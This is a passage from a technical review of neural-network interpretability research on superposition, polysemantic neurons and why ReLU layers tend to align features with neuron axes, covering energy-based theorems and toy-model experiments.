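The last two terms add up to −(x₁ + x₂), which is the correction that the first two need. This solution fails if the network must output |x₁| and |x₂| separately, because the first output needs the correction −x₁ and the second needs −x₂, while the mixed pair can supply only multiples of x₁ + x₂. Four neurons are then enough only if each receives a single feature. The case for giving each feature its own neurons is therefore stronger when later layers need the results separately than when they need only the sum.

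These results concern exact computation with enough neurons. A network with fewer neurons than functions cannot compute them all exactly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a naive solution that assigns one neuron to each function until the neurons run out and ignores the remaining functions. Whether training produces this solution depends on how the loss weighs large errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the network trained on squared error computed half the features and ignored the rest. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises a completely missed feature much more heavily, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron contributed to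 10 to 12 features.

Networks also mix features when they have neurons to spare. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes small networks trained on absolute values and on the logical AND of pairs of inputs, with enough neurons for an aligned solution with zero error. Under many training settings, the networks got stuck at a small error instead. Much wider networks did reach zero error, but with polysemantic neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a similar result for ANDs. The trained networks spread each AND over as many neurons as they could, even when one neuron was available for every AND.

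### When the diagonal is the cheap direction

The argument from separate computation reverses when the task combines the features, as max(a − b, 0) did earlier. Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each be positive or negative, and the next layer needs ReLU(x₁ + x₂). A single neuron on the diagonal computes this exactly. Neurons that each receive only one feature can't compute it, however many there are, because D is zero for every sum of their outputs.

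The resulting error can be large. If each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the target is 2 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise. The best approximation that treats the features separately is 0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. It is off by 0.5 in all four cases, so its mean squared error is 0.25, a third of the target's variance. The logical AND of two features that are 0 or 1 is similar, since it equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

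Multiplication provides another example, again from *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

lets a network multiply by approximating two squares, using some neurons that receive x + y and others that receive x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic. Yet the layer has only two features and plenty of neurons, so superposition can't be the explanation.

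### Is the sum then the feature?

If researchers may choose the features after looking at the neurons, no observation could count against the claim that features lie on neuron axes. As with a − b earlier, a defender of the aligned code could then count x₁ + x₂ as the real feature, since it does lie on a neuron axis. The post on polysemanticity concedes that this choice is arguably a matter of perspective.

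Elhage and colleagues give three working definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and they wrote the paper with one particularly in mind, which defines features as the neurons of sufficiently large models. Under that definition, features in a large enough model align with neurons automatically, so ReLU isn't needed to explain the alignment.

A later post, *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, distinguishes three meanings of "feature": a basic step of the algorithm that the network implements, a noticeable property of the input that researchers can manipulate inside the model, and a variable that a theorist specifies in advance. Under the third meaning, the argument is not circular, because the two-feature calculations define x₁ and x₂ before introducing any neurons, and the claim that the aligned code works better is true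 for some tasks and false for ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The first reading can also avoid circularity if the features are defined by the function to be computed, not by the neurons. Dereich and Kassing proved that the lines along which a piecewise linear function bends, and the sizes of the bends, are the same whichever network computes it. In principle, someone could discover from inputs and outputs alone that x₁ + x₂ matters, and then predict that any network with one hidden layer that computes the function exactly has a neuron on the diagonal. Yamins and Nayebi's matching theorem also identifies neurons by their bends. Defining features this way makes the thesis testable but narrows it to the claim that a neuron axis is the efficient place for a variable to which the task applies its own nonlinear function, whether or not people would name that variable.

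The reply is weaker for smooth targets, which have no bends to locate. For the product of x and y,

xy = ((tx + y/t)² − (tx − y/t)²)/4

holds for every nonzero t, so infinitely many pairs of directions serve equally well and the task doesn't single one out.

Identifying the right variables is hard even in a small trained network. The post on generic features was written by someone who once proposed that a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock) multiplies using sums and differences. Later work found that the network's neurons approximate a trigonometric integral instead. According to the post, every feature that researchers can definitively call a basic step of a network's computation comes from a toy model trained on an algorithmic task.

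## The energy cost of keeping mixed neurons nonnegative

The bias that lets a rotated code pass through ReLU intact also makes the neurons more active. If training penalises activity, the bias increases the penalty by an amount that depends on the rotation. The usual measure of activity is the activity energy, the average over inputs of h₁² + h₂² + …. Each neuron contributes the variance of its activation plus the square of its mean.

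Let the features s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. In the aligned code, each neuron needs a bias of 1 to stay nonnegative, so h = (s₁ + 1, s₂ + 1). Each activation has variance 1/3 and mean 1, and the total energy is 2(1/3 + 1) = 8/3. In the 45° code, the neurons receive (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and (s₁ + s₂)/√2. The variances are still 1/3, but both inputs can fall as low as −√2, so each neuron needs a bias of √2. The total energy is 2(1/3 + 2) = 14/3.

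A linear readout recovers the features exactly from either the aligned or the rotated code, with the same sum of squared weights, so the two differ only in energy. At an angle θ, each neuron needs a bias of |cos θ| + |sin θ| to stay nonnegative, which brings the total energy to 8/3 + 2|sin 2θ|. Even a 10° rotation uses 26% more energy than the aligned code.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, generalised this to any number of features and neurons. They wanted to explain why single neurons in the brain often track a single variable, such as an animal's position. Their first theorem makes four assumptions:

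- The features are independent, with mean zero, the same variance σ² and the same range from −a to a.
- The activations are linear in the features, h = Ms + b.
- No activation is ever negative.
- The variances of the activations add up to a fixed number C.

Among all such codes, those with the least activity energy are the ones in which each neuron responds to at most one feature.

The proof follows the two-neuron example. Because the features are independent, they can all reach their worst values on the same input. The weighted sum in neuron j can therefore fall to −a(|Mⱼ₁| + |Mⱼ₂| + …), and the bias has to make up for all of it. For two features, the square of that bias is

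a²(|Mⱼ₁| + |Mⱼ₂|)² = a²(Mⱼ₁² + Mⱼ₂²) + 2a²|Mⱼ₁||Mⱼ₂|.

The squared weights, summed over all neurons, equal C/σ² for every code. The total energy is therefore (1 + a²/σ²)C plus a cross term 2a²|Mⱼ₁||Mⱼ₂| for each neuron j, which is zero only if the neuron has zero weight on one of the features. In the example, C = 2/3 and a²/σ² = 3, so the fixed part is 8/3. The cross terms of the 45° code add 2.

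A layer with fixed variance can reach the minimum even if it puts all its variance into one feature and drops the others. The second theorem rules this out by requiring a linear readout to reproduce the data exactly. The data may be a mixture of the features if the features enter it along perpendicular directions of equal length. The squared readout weights must also add up to a fixed number K. Otherwise there would be no minimum, because halving every activation and doubling every readout weight would always reduce the energy. Under these assumptions, the lowest-energy codes represent every feature and never mix two on one neuron, though several neurons may represent the same feature.

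### Pairs of neurons avoid the bias

The published version of the second theorem didn't assume that the code was linear, and without that assumption it is false. Whittington and colleagues have since corrected it, crediting Jacob Zavatone-Veth with finding the error. Their counterexample uses sign pairs. With u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, four neurons compute

ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v), ReLU(−v).

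Every neuron mixes both features, yet the energy is only 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same K. The 4/3 is half of 8/3 because four neurons in sign pairs use K = 4, twice the value in the two-neuron example. The correction also proves that no nonnegative code with K = 4 has an energy below 2/3.

An aligned set of pairs, ReLU(s₁), ReLU(−s₁) and so on, also has an energy of 2/3. Since ReLU(u)² + ReLU(−u)² = u², the energy of any set of pairs is the average squared length of the feature vector, which a rotation doesn't change. Energy therefore doesn't favour any rotation for symmetric features coded in pairs. The theorem covers layers in which ReLU never clips anything, so ReLU sets the lower limit on activations but its corner at zero doesn't change them.

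Whether pairs are worth using depends on how often a feature is absent. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, studied nonnegative codes for a single variable I under penalties on activity and readout weights. The optimal code puts I on one channel, with no opposite partner, if

P(I = 0) > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²).

If a feature is present with probability p, and its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when present, the right side is 3p/4, so one channel is best when p is below 4/7.

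Sparse nonnegative features therefore need neither a partner neuron nor a bias in the aligned code, while a rotated code needs one or the other. For two independent features of this kind with p = 0.05, the aligned code has an energy of 2p/3, or 0.033. In the 45° code, the neuron that receives the difference needs a bias of 1/√2, which raises the total energy to 0.533, sixteen times as much. Splitting that neuron into a pair brings the energy back to 0.033 but raises the sum of the squared readout weights from 2 to 3.

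### The range of joint values decides

The proof uses independence only to guarantee that the features can reach their extremes together. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are instead spread evenly over the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1, so that one must be near zero whenever the other is large. The aligned code still needs a bias of 1 per neuron, because each feature still reaches −1. But (s₁ + s₂)/√2 never falls below −1/√2, so the 45° code needs a bias of only 0.71. The aligned code therefore uses an energy of 7/3, and the rotated code uses 4/3.

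| Joint range of s₁ and s₂ | Code | Bias per neuron | Variance per neuron | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square, each from −1 to 1 | aligned | 1 | 1/3 | 8/3 |
| square | 45° | √2 | 1/3 | 14/3 |
| disc of radius 1 | any rotation | 1 | 1/4 | 5/2 |
| diamond | aligned | 1 | 1/6 | 7/3 |
| diamond | 45° | 1/√2 | 1/6 | 4/3 |

The disc, which extends equally far in every direction, is the borderline case. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) gives a related result for ReLU neurons tuned to evenly spaced points on a circle. When the inputs are uniformly distributed on the circle, a penalty on the sum of the activations does not determine the orientation of the code.

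Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) turned this into an exact condition in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. Their network is a linear autoencoder with nonnegative activations and more neurons than features. It must reproduce the features exactly while minimising the activity energy plus λ times the sum of all squared weights. The weight penalty is lowest whenever the features' directions in the hidden layer are perpendicular, so it is the same for the aligned code and its rotations. Only the activity energy differs between them, so λ drops out of the condition.

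To state it for two features, subtract each feature's mean and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its lowest value −mⱼ is no further from zero than its highest. Let c be the covariance of the two features and B(w₁, w₂) the bias needed by a neuron that receives w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. The optimal code keeps the features on separate neurons exactly when

B(w₁, w₂)² + 2w₁w₂c > w₁²m₁² + w₂²m₂²

for every pair of nonzero weights. The left side is the energy of one mixed neuron and the right side that of two separate ones, after cancelling the variances that they share. A single pair of weights that violates the inequality is enough to make some mixing worthwhile.

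Equivalently, the features stay separate if the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex shape that contains every data point) encloses the ellipse defined by m₁, m₂ and c. In the examples above, c = 0 and m₁ = m₂ = 1, so the ellipse is the unit circle. The square encloses this circle, while the diamond fits inside it. Cutting the four corners off the square symmetrically makes no difference until |s₁| + |s₂| is limited to √2, which removes 17% of the area.

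Strongly dependent features can therefore still belong on separate neurons, as long as every combination of their extreme values occurs somewhere in the data, however rarely. The least realistic part of the result is that such rare combinations count fully, which follows from requiring perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues show this with four data points at the corners of a square, one of which has a probability of only 1%. When reconstruction errors were penalised heavily, the code was aligned with the neuron axes, but under a lighter penalty the network accepted an error on the rare point and mixed the features.

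*Convex Efficient Coding* extends the condition to features whose input directions aren't perpendicular. The weight penalty is then lower when the hidden directions lean towards or away from each other as the input directions do. This can mix features that would otherwise stay separate, or do the reverse, so the outcome now depends on λ.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington also asked when rotating an optimal nonnegative code keeps every activation nonnegative. Such a rotation would change neither the energy nor the size of the readout weights. They proved that the only possible rotations are reorderings of the neurons if the joint activity fills enough of a box. In their example, two neurons that respond to separate stretches of a line met this condition, but after they moved the two responses closer together, the code could rotate.

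### What the networks learned

The theorems describe optimal codes, and both groups tested whether training finds them. Whittington and colleagues mixed six independent uniform features with a random orthogonal matrix and trained linear networks with 188 hidden neurons to output linear combinations of the features. With penalties on negative activations, activity energy and squared weights, the hidden neurons specialised in single features. When the researchers removed any one penalty, the neurons mixed features. A penalty on the sum of absolute activations, which encourages sparsity, did not separate the features at the strengths they tried, so nonnegativity seems to have an effect here beyond encouraging sparsity.

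They also trained networks with five hidden ReLU layers. When the inputs were linear mixtures of the features, every layer kept the features in separate neurons. When they cubed each input, only the later layers did, because the early layers had to undo the cubing, which the linear theory doesn't cover.

Dorrell and colleagues varied the range of the data in their experiments. In one task, a network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons received a 9 × 9 image with one pixel switched on and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in that region it lay. Separate groups of neurons encoded the two answers when activity and weights were penalised, but neurons responded to both without the constraints.

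Removing one extreme combination of the two answers from the training data had no effect, but removing more combinations from the same corner produced mixed neurons. Removing combinations along the diagonals, starting from the middle, did not produce them. Duplicating examples along a diagonal, which correlates the answers without restricting their range, caused less mixing than removing a corner that created the same statistical dependence. A nonlinear autoencoder with three features showed the same pattern.

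Recurrent networks trained to produce two cosine waves mixed or separated them depending on which combinations of values the waves could take. When one frequency is twice the other, cos 2t = −1 only when cos t = 0, so two corners of the joint range are missing, and the networks mixed the waves. When the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the networks separated them.

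These experiments add or remove a whole set of constraints, or change the data. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) changed only the final activation function. They first proved an alignment theorem for classifiers that have exactly as many neurons as features and whose features are nonnegative and exponentially distributed within each class. The theorem again assumes nonnegative activations, a fixed variance and the least activity energy. They then trained otherwise identical encoders with either a ReLU or no nonlinearity on the last layer, using ten random seeds. Both kinds of encoder recovered the features almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. Only the ReLU encoders put each feature on a single neuron, and they did so only when the features were sparse and nonnegative, not when they were spread over a sphere.

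The alignment was slow to appear, although weight decay sped it up considerably. When the features could be negative, alignment became substantially worse.

### From the theorem to ordinary training

ReLU guarantees nonnegative activations in any network that uses it, but the energy cost is harder to find in ordinary training. Dorrell and colleagues point to weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights, as do Zhou and Klindt. However, the proof by Dorrell and colleagues shows that this penalty alone cannot select the aligned code in their linear setting. The aligned and 45° codes have equally large weights, and a bias adds nothing to the penalty if weight decay excludes it. This agrees with the results of Whittington and colleagues, whose linear networks mixed features once the activity penalty was removed. In their account, the weight penalty supports the activity penalty by stopping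 the network from shrinking its activations and compensating with large weights.

Weight decay does favour the aligned code in two situations. The first is when it covers the biases, since in the square example the squared hidden biases add up to 2 in the aligned code and 4 in the 45° code. The second is when a network uses sign pairs instead of biases for sparse nonnegative features, since the rotated code then needs larger weights, as in the calculation with p = 0.05. Developers normally train language models with weight decay but without a penalty on hidden activations, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to those models.

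Weight decay can also organise neurons without favouring single features. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, found that it promotes condensation in two-layer ReLU networks, in which the weights of many neurons come to point in the same few directions. Each shared direction can be a mixture of features just as easily as a single feature.

With tanh, features centred on zero need no bias, so the activity energy is the same at every rotation. The energy added by a bias therefore can't explain the alignment with tanh axes that *The Spotlight Resonance Method* reported. Rotation still matters because tanh's outputs must stay between −1 and 1. A 45° code for the square has to shrink by a factor of √2 to fit within those limits, which doubles the squared readout weights.

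GELU and SiLU lie between these cases because their outputs can fall to about −0.17 and −0.28. The theorems don't cover negative activations, but treating these values simply as lower limits gives a rough estimate of the effect. Each neuron's bias can then be 0.17 smaller with GELU and 0.28 smaller with SiLU. For features between −1 and 1, the energy gap between the 45° code and the aligned one shrinks from 2 with ReLU to 1.72 with GELU and 1.54 with SiLU.

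The scale of the features now matters too. With ReLU, the 45° code uses 1.75 times as much energy as the aligned code whether the features range over ±1 or ±0.01. With a limit of −0.17, neither code needs a bias if the features stay within ±0.12, so the two codes have the same energy. With SiLU's limit, the same is true within ±0.20.

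## Toy superposition models with and without a hidden nonlinearity

Most of the calculations so far used layers with at least as many neurons as features. When features outnumber neurons, some features must share neurons or go unrepresented, and it is less obvious that the neuron axes still matter. Elhage and colleagues studied this case in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

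They trained the networks on synthetic data, so they knew the features in advance. An input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network has to reproduce all n values after passing them through m hidden coordinates, where m is smaller than n. The loss weights each feature's squared error by an importance Iᵢ:

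L = average over inputs of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

As before, p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is present.

### ReLU only at the output

The first model has a linear hidden layer:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i, and the transpose of W reads it back. In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 hidden coordinates, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and did not store the other fifteen, which account for 17% of the total importance. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, starting with the less important ones. The first shared arrangement to appear was the antipodal pair, in which two features lie along opposite directions. Triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra also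 appeared in networks of this type.

A network with two equally important features and one hidden coordinate shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each feature is present with probability p. If the network stores only the first feature and always outputs the average value of the second, its expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. It can instead store both as an antipodal pair, h = x₁ − x₂, and output ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is present, both outputs are exact, because the ReLU sets the absent feature's negative value to zero. When both are present, each output is off by the smaller of the two values, so the expected squared error is p²/3. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.016 if the network drops a feature and 0.0008 if the features share the coordinate. If both features are always present, these errors are 0.083 and 0.333. They are equal at p = 4/7.

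These results do not depend on the hidden axes. The hidden layer is linear and the output depends on W only through WᵀW, so replacing W by OW, for any orthogonal matrix O, leaves the output unchanged. The ReLU singles out only the output axes, which coincide with the features by construction.

### ReLU on the hidden layer

The second model adds a ReLU to the hidden layer and keeps everything else:

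h = ReLU(Wx),  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

With a hidden nonlinearity, W can be read directly as a table of which features feed which neurons. Elhage and colleagues used 10 features and 5 neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 networks at each sparsity level and displayed the one with the lowest loss, because networks this small were hard to optimise.

With dense features, the best networks had monosemantic neurons. As the features became sparser, polysemantic neurons appeared alongside the monosemantic ones and eventually replaced them. The polysemantic neurons represented a few features each at first, then gradually more. Marius Hobbhahn independently repeated these experiments and reported the same results.

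Even the shared codes were aligned with the axes in a weaker sense, because each feature typically corresponded to a set of neurons. For example, five neurons form ten pairs, so each of ten features can have its own pair, with a direction such as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/√2. A feature present at strength 1 then produces a readout of 1 for itself, 0.5 for the six features that share one of its neurons, and 0 for the other three. A negative output bias can partly suppress the unwanted 0.5 readouts. The hidden ReLU removes nothing because no weight is negative. Most rotations of the code would introduce negative weights, and the ReLU would then remove part of the signal.

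Picking the best of 1,000 runs helps test whether the aligned code has lower loss. The best run is weaker evidence of which code training usually produces, although Elhage and colleagues report that typical solutions were often similar to the best ones.

### Positive biases cancel the hidden ReLU

The hidden-ReLU model has no hidden bias, and its result depends on this. With a bias, training shifts the neurons into ReLU's linear range. Elhage and colleagues called this "a significant mark against studying this toy model", because the ReLU doesn't help the network and only restricts how it can store information.

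The restriction reduces how many features a single neuron can store. Without a bias, h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero both when only the second feature is present and when neither is, so the second feature is lost. With a bias of 1, h = 1 + x₁ − x₂ is never negative. The outputs ReLU(h − 1) and ReLU(1 − h) then reproduce the antipodal pair, so the neuron stores two features instead of one. With large enough biases, the whole hidden-ReLU model becomes equivalent to the model with ReLU only at the output, and its hidden representation can again be rotated freely.

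Removing the bias doesn't prevent this if there are many features, because a network can replace the bias with a weighted sum of them. Suppose 1,000 features are each present with probability 0.1, with values uniform between 0 and 1 when present, and a neuron gives each a weight of 0.02. Their weighted sum averages 1 and typically varies by only about 0.11, so it works almost like a constant. With ten features, the variation is about as large as the average, so the sum can't replace the bias. Elhage and colleagues chose such a small model partly to avoid this problem.

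For pure storage, then, a hidden ReLU favours the neuron axes only if something prevents or penalises the shift. The activity penalty of Whittington and colleagues would apply to the shift, but the loss in *Toy Models of Superposition* has no such term.

### A task that needs the nonlinearity

To remove the incentive for this evasion, Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer something nonlinear to compute. The features now take values between −1 and 1 when present, and the network has to output the absolute value of each:

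h = ReLU(W₁x),  y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

If every hidden neuron stayed in its linear range, the output ReLU would be the only nonlinearity left, and it can't turn a straight line into a V-shaped curve.

With 3 features and 6 neurons, training found the aligned code. Each feature xᵢ had two neurons, which computed ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) up to the scale of the weights.

The larger version had 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. At two neurons per feature, the network can fit only 20 features, but the other 80 account for 1.2% of the total importance. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, neurons represented multiple features and the network still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

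Between these extremes, many neurons were monosemantic and a minority were highly polysemantic. The neurons that represented the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many others had a large weight for one primary feature and small weights for one or more secondary features. Such a neuron looks monosemantic if you examine only the inputs that activate it most strongly. Researchers had already described language-model neurons that seem to respond to one feature at high activations and to a mixture at lower ones.

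### Asymmetric superposition

Elhage and colleagues traced the weights of one network that shared only a few neurons, and found an arrangement that they call asymmetric superposition. Their schematic example has input weights of 2 and −½ for two features a and b, and output weights of ½ and 2:

h = ReLU(2a − b/2),  contribution to |a|: h/2,  contribution to |b|: 2h.

If a = 0 and b = −1, then h = 0.5. The neuron correctly contributes 1 to |b|, but it also adds a small error of 0.25 to |a|. If a = 1 and b = 0, then h = 2. The neuron correctly contributes 1 to |a|, but it also adds 4 to |b|, which should be zero.

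A second neuron corrects the large error by inhibiting the output for b whenever a is positive. For instance, ReLU(a) with an output weight of −4 cancels the unwanted 4. A stronger negative weight would also work, because the output ReLU sets negative sums to zero. When only b is present, the second neuron outputs zero and leaves the correct answer unchanged.

A symmetric neuron ReLU(a − b) with output weights of 1 makes an error of 1 in both directions. The asymmetric version reduces one error to 0.25 and concentrates the rest where another neuron can suppress it. This depends on having a ReLU in both the hidden layer and the output.

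*Compressed Computation* criticises earlier toy models of this kind because their computation is largely trivial. Here each output depends on a single feature, so the task especially suits the aligned code.

### What sharing costs

The nonlinearity in these networks favours one feature per neuron, because it turns mixed inputs into cross terms. A shortage of neurons favours sharing them, since a neuron reserved for one feature is unavailable to the rest. Sparsity determines how often features that share neurons conflict. If each feature is present with probability p, dropping one adds an error roughly proportional to p, while errors from two features appearing together are proportional to p².

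The loss function and the readout also matter. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. Its features were very sparse, with only two active on average, yet under squared error it didn't share its neurons, as described earlier. Its linear readout, which has neither a ReLU nor a bias, is probably an important difference from the absolute-value model, because nothing removes the small errors that a shared neuron adds to the many outputs that should be zero.

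Every loss exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly across the features and produced a shared code. In the code for exponent 4, each feature has strong input weights, about 0.34, to its own small set of neurons and weak negative weights, about −0.02, to all others. The set identifies the feature. When they moved one feature's activation values onto another's neurons, the largest output was always the second feature's.

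This code is polysemantic, but each feature uses only five to seven of the 50 neurons, whereas a random direction would involve all of them. The solution was the same when the features entered the network along random, nearly perpendicular directions, so the input coordinates don't explain this pattern.

An earlier version of this network also appeared to share neurons under squared error, and its loss was lower than if it had ignored half the features. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and others traced this advantage to a connection that bypassed the hidden layer and added a linear mixture of the inputs to the target. The advantage disappeared without this mixture. A lower loss than the aligned baseline is therefore not enough to show shared computation.

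Having fewer neurons than features also makes the code less predictable. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network had a hidden layer of 8, 16 or 32 ReLU neurons for 64 features, and a linear output. With 32 neurons, both networks in a pair represented nearly all the features but grouped them differently. At every size, almost every neuron's weights on the shared features had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other network. Yamins and Nayebi's matching theorem doesn't rule this out, because an affine map generally can't turn one compressed mixture of 64 features into another.

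### Equal loss, different neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) set the number of neurons independently of the input size. They randomly projected 512 features, of which 8 were present on average, into 64 dimensions. The model then had to recover the original features using a hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, usually 1,024 of them. The input was therefore in superposition, although there were usually more neurons than features.

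To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. They called the neuron monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and another 5 had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. For this task, a code aligned with the neuron axes had the same loss as the alternatives, and the learning rate determined which solution training reached.

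Monosemantic neurons also had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had positive ones. A negative bias is useful because the projection makes the features overlap, so a neuron that reads one feature also receives noise from the others. If each projected feature has length 1, two of them typically overlap by about 1/8, and the noise is about 0.2. The threshold set by a negative bias can remove most of this noise.

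Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training. They started the biases near −1, so that almost no neuron was active, and let weight decay slowly raise them until learning began. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final networks minimised the original loss. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with similar or slightly lower losses. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the hidden activations, made networks about as monosemantic at its best setting, but too strong a penalty worsened performance.

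Even these networks retained a group of polysemantic neurons, numbering 33 for 32 input dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. These neurons mainly implemented a linear function of the input. This fits the way networks avoid the nonlinearity in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where neurons with positive biases together act as an approximately linear layer, in which features can be mixed across neurons without penalty. The neurons that rely on ReLU's threshold specialise.

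Changing the number of neurons reveals when the aligned code starts to pay. The comparison is between networks started with negative biases and less monosemantic ones started with biases near zero:

| Number of neurons, for 512 features | Loss with negative initial biases |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

Increasing the number of features per input instead reduced the number of monosemantic neurons. The decline began at about 16 features per input, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left at around 128, twice the number of input dimensions.

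When the task was to recover absolute values instead, which demanded more of the nonlinearity, the more monosemantic networks did have lower losses, but training produced them less reliably. A negative initial bias was no longer enough, and Jermyn and colleagues also needed a high learning rate or slower decay of the biases.

### Sharing by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) gives another explanation for why features share neurons even when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random starting weights can give two features their strongest connection to the same neuron, and training can then reinforce the overlap. Lecomte et al. call this incidental polysemanticity.

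The basic model is a network with a linear hidden layer, ReLU at the output and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Each input contains exactly one feature. Reducing the reconstruction error makes each of a feature's weights grow in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks every nonzero weight towards zero at the same constant rate. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and those below it shrink. The threshold rises as the feature's reconstruction improves, until only one large weight is left.

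If two features share a neuron and their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and one of them has to move. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and the features can keep sharing the neuron. With n features and m neurons, each pair starts on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and half of those collisions have opposite signs. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed fairly well with the formula.

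Here the L1 penalty drives each feature onto a single neuron and distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. Without it, the hidden layer could be rotated freely, as in the first model of Elhage and colleagues, and counting polysemantic neurons would be meaningless. This mechanism therefore doesn't show the effect of a hidden ReLU, which would prevent the opposite-sign arrangement by erasing the feature with the negative weight.

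Features also never appear together in this data, so sharing a neuron causes no errors. If they sometimes did, each opposite-sign pair would produce errors, as in the calculation with p². The broader conclusion doesn't depend on these details. Lecomte et al. also found that noise in the neurons can cause incidental polysemanticity, and Jermyn and colleagues obtained many polysemantic neurons in a model with a hidden ReLU and twice as many neurons as features.

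### A comparison that changed the output function

A blog post from MIT, *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, appears to test directly whether GELU and SiLU favour the neuron axes less than ReLU does. It compares all three with sigmoid, tanh and SoLU, in which strongly active neurons suppress others in the same layer. GELU and SiLU left more features unshared than ReLU when features were very sparse, and the post suggests that they may therefore make larger models more interpretable.

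The networks in this comparison compute

h = Wx,  x′ = f(Wᵀh + b),

and only f changes. The hidden layer is linear throughout, so replacing W by OW still gives an identical network, whether f is ReLU, GELU or anything else. The post plots how features are distributed over the five hidden "neurons", but the same trained network could be rewritten with quite different plots.

The experiment measures how well an output function f removes interference. If two features form an antipodal pair with weights 1 and −1 and no bias, and only the first is present, at strength 1, the outputs should be 1 and 0 but are f(1) and f(−1).

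| Output function f | f(1) | f(−1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.841 | −0.159 | 0.05 |
| SiLU | 0.731 | −0.269 | 0.14 |
| tanh | 0.762 | −0.762 | 0.64 |

A network that drops one of two equally common features makes an error of 1 on half of these inputs, or 0.5 on average. In this simple calculation, sharing adds no error with ReLU and a little with GELU and SiLU, but with tanh it adds more error than dropping a feature would. Trained networks can adjust their weights and biases, so the exact numbers will differ, but the order agrees with the experiment, in which tanh networks behaved almost like linear ones.

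The post's results for two features and one hidden coordinate are easier to interpret, because the only way to rotate a single coordinate is to flip its sign. They show whether the features share the coordinate, which is a question about superposition. A researcher at Redwood Research also reported large differences between activation functions when he replicated experiments from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Those experiments used the model with a linear hidden layer, so they don't test hidden alignment either.

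### Smooth functions in the hidden layer

A proper test puts GELU or SiLU in the hidden layer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) does this for networks trained on modular arithmetic, with three random seeds per activation function. It counts a neuron as structured if its input weights trace a clear periodic wave across the numbers in the task. ReLU, GELU, SiLU, tanh and a quadratic function all produced a substantial number of structured neurons, and for all but tanh, the phases of their waves obeyed nearly the same relation. Neurons can therefore specialise in this way without ReLU's corner. Since the task has no list of independent features to store, the result can't show how much worse a rotated code would be.

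*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, using data grouped into 25 clusters. Within each cluster, the target depends on a different direction in the input. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons must predict the target without being told which cluster an input comes from.

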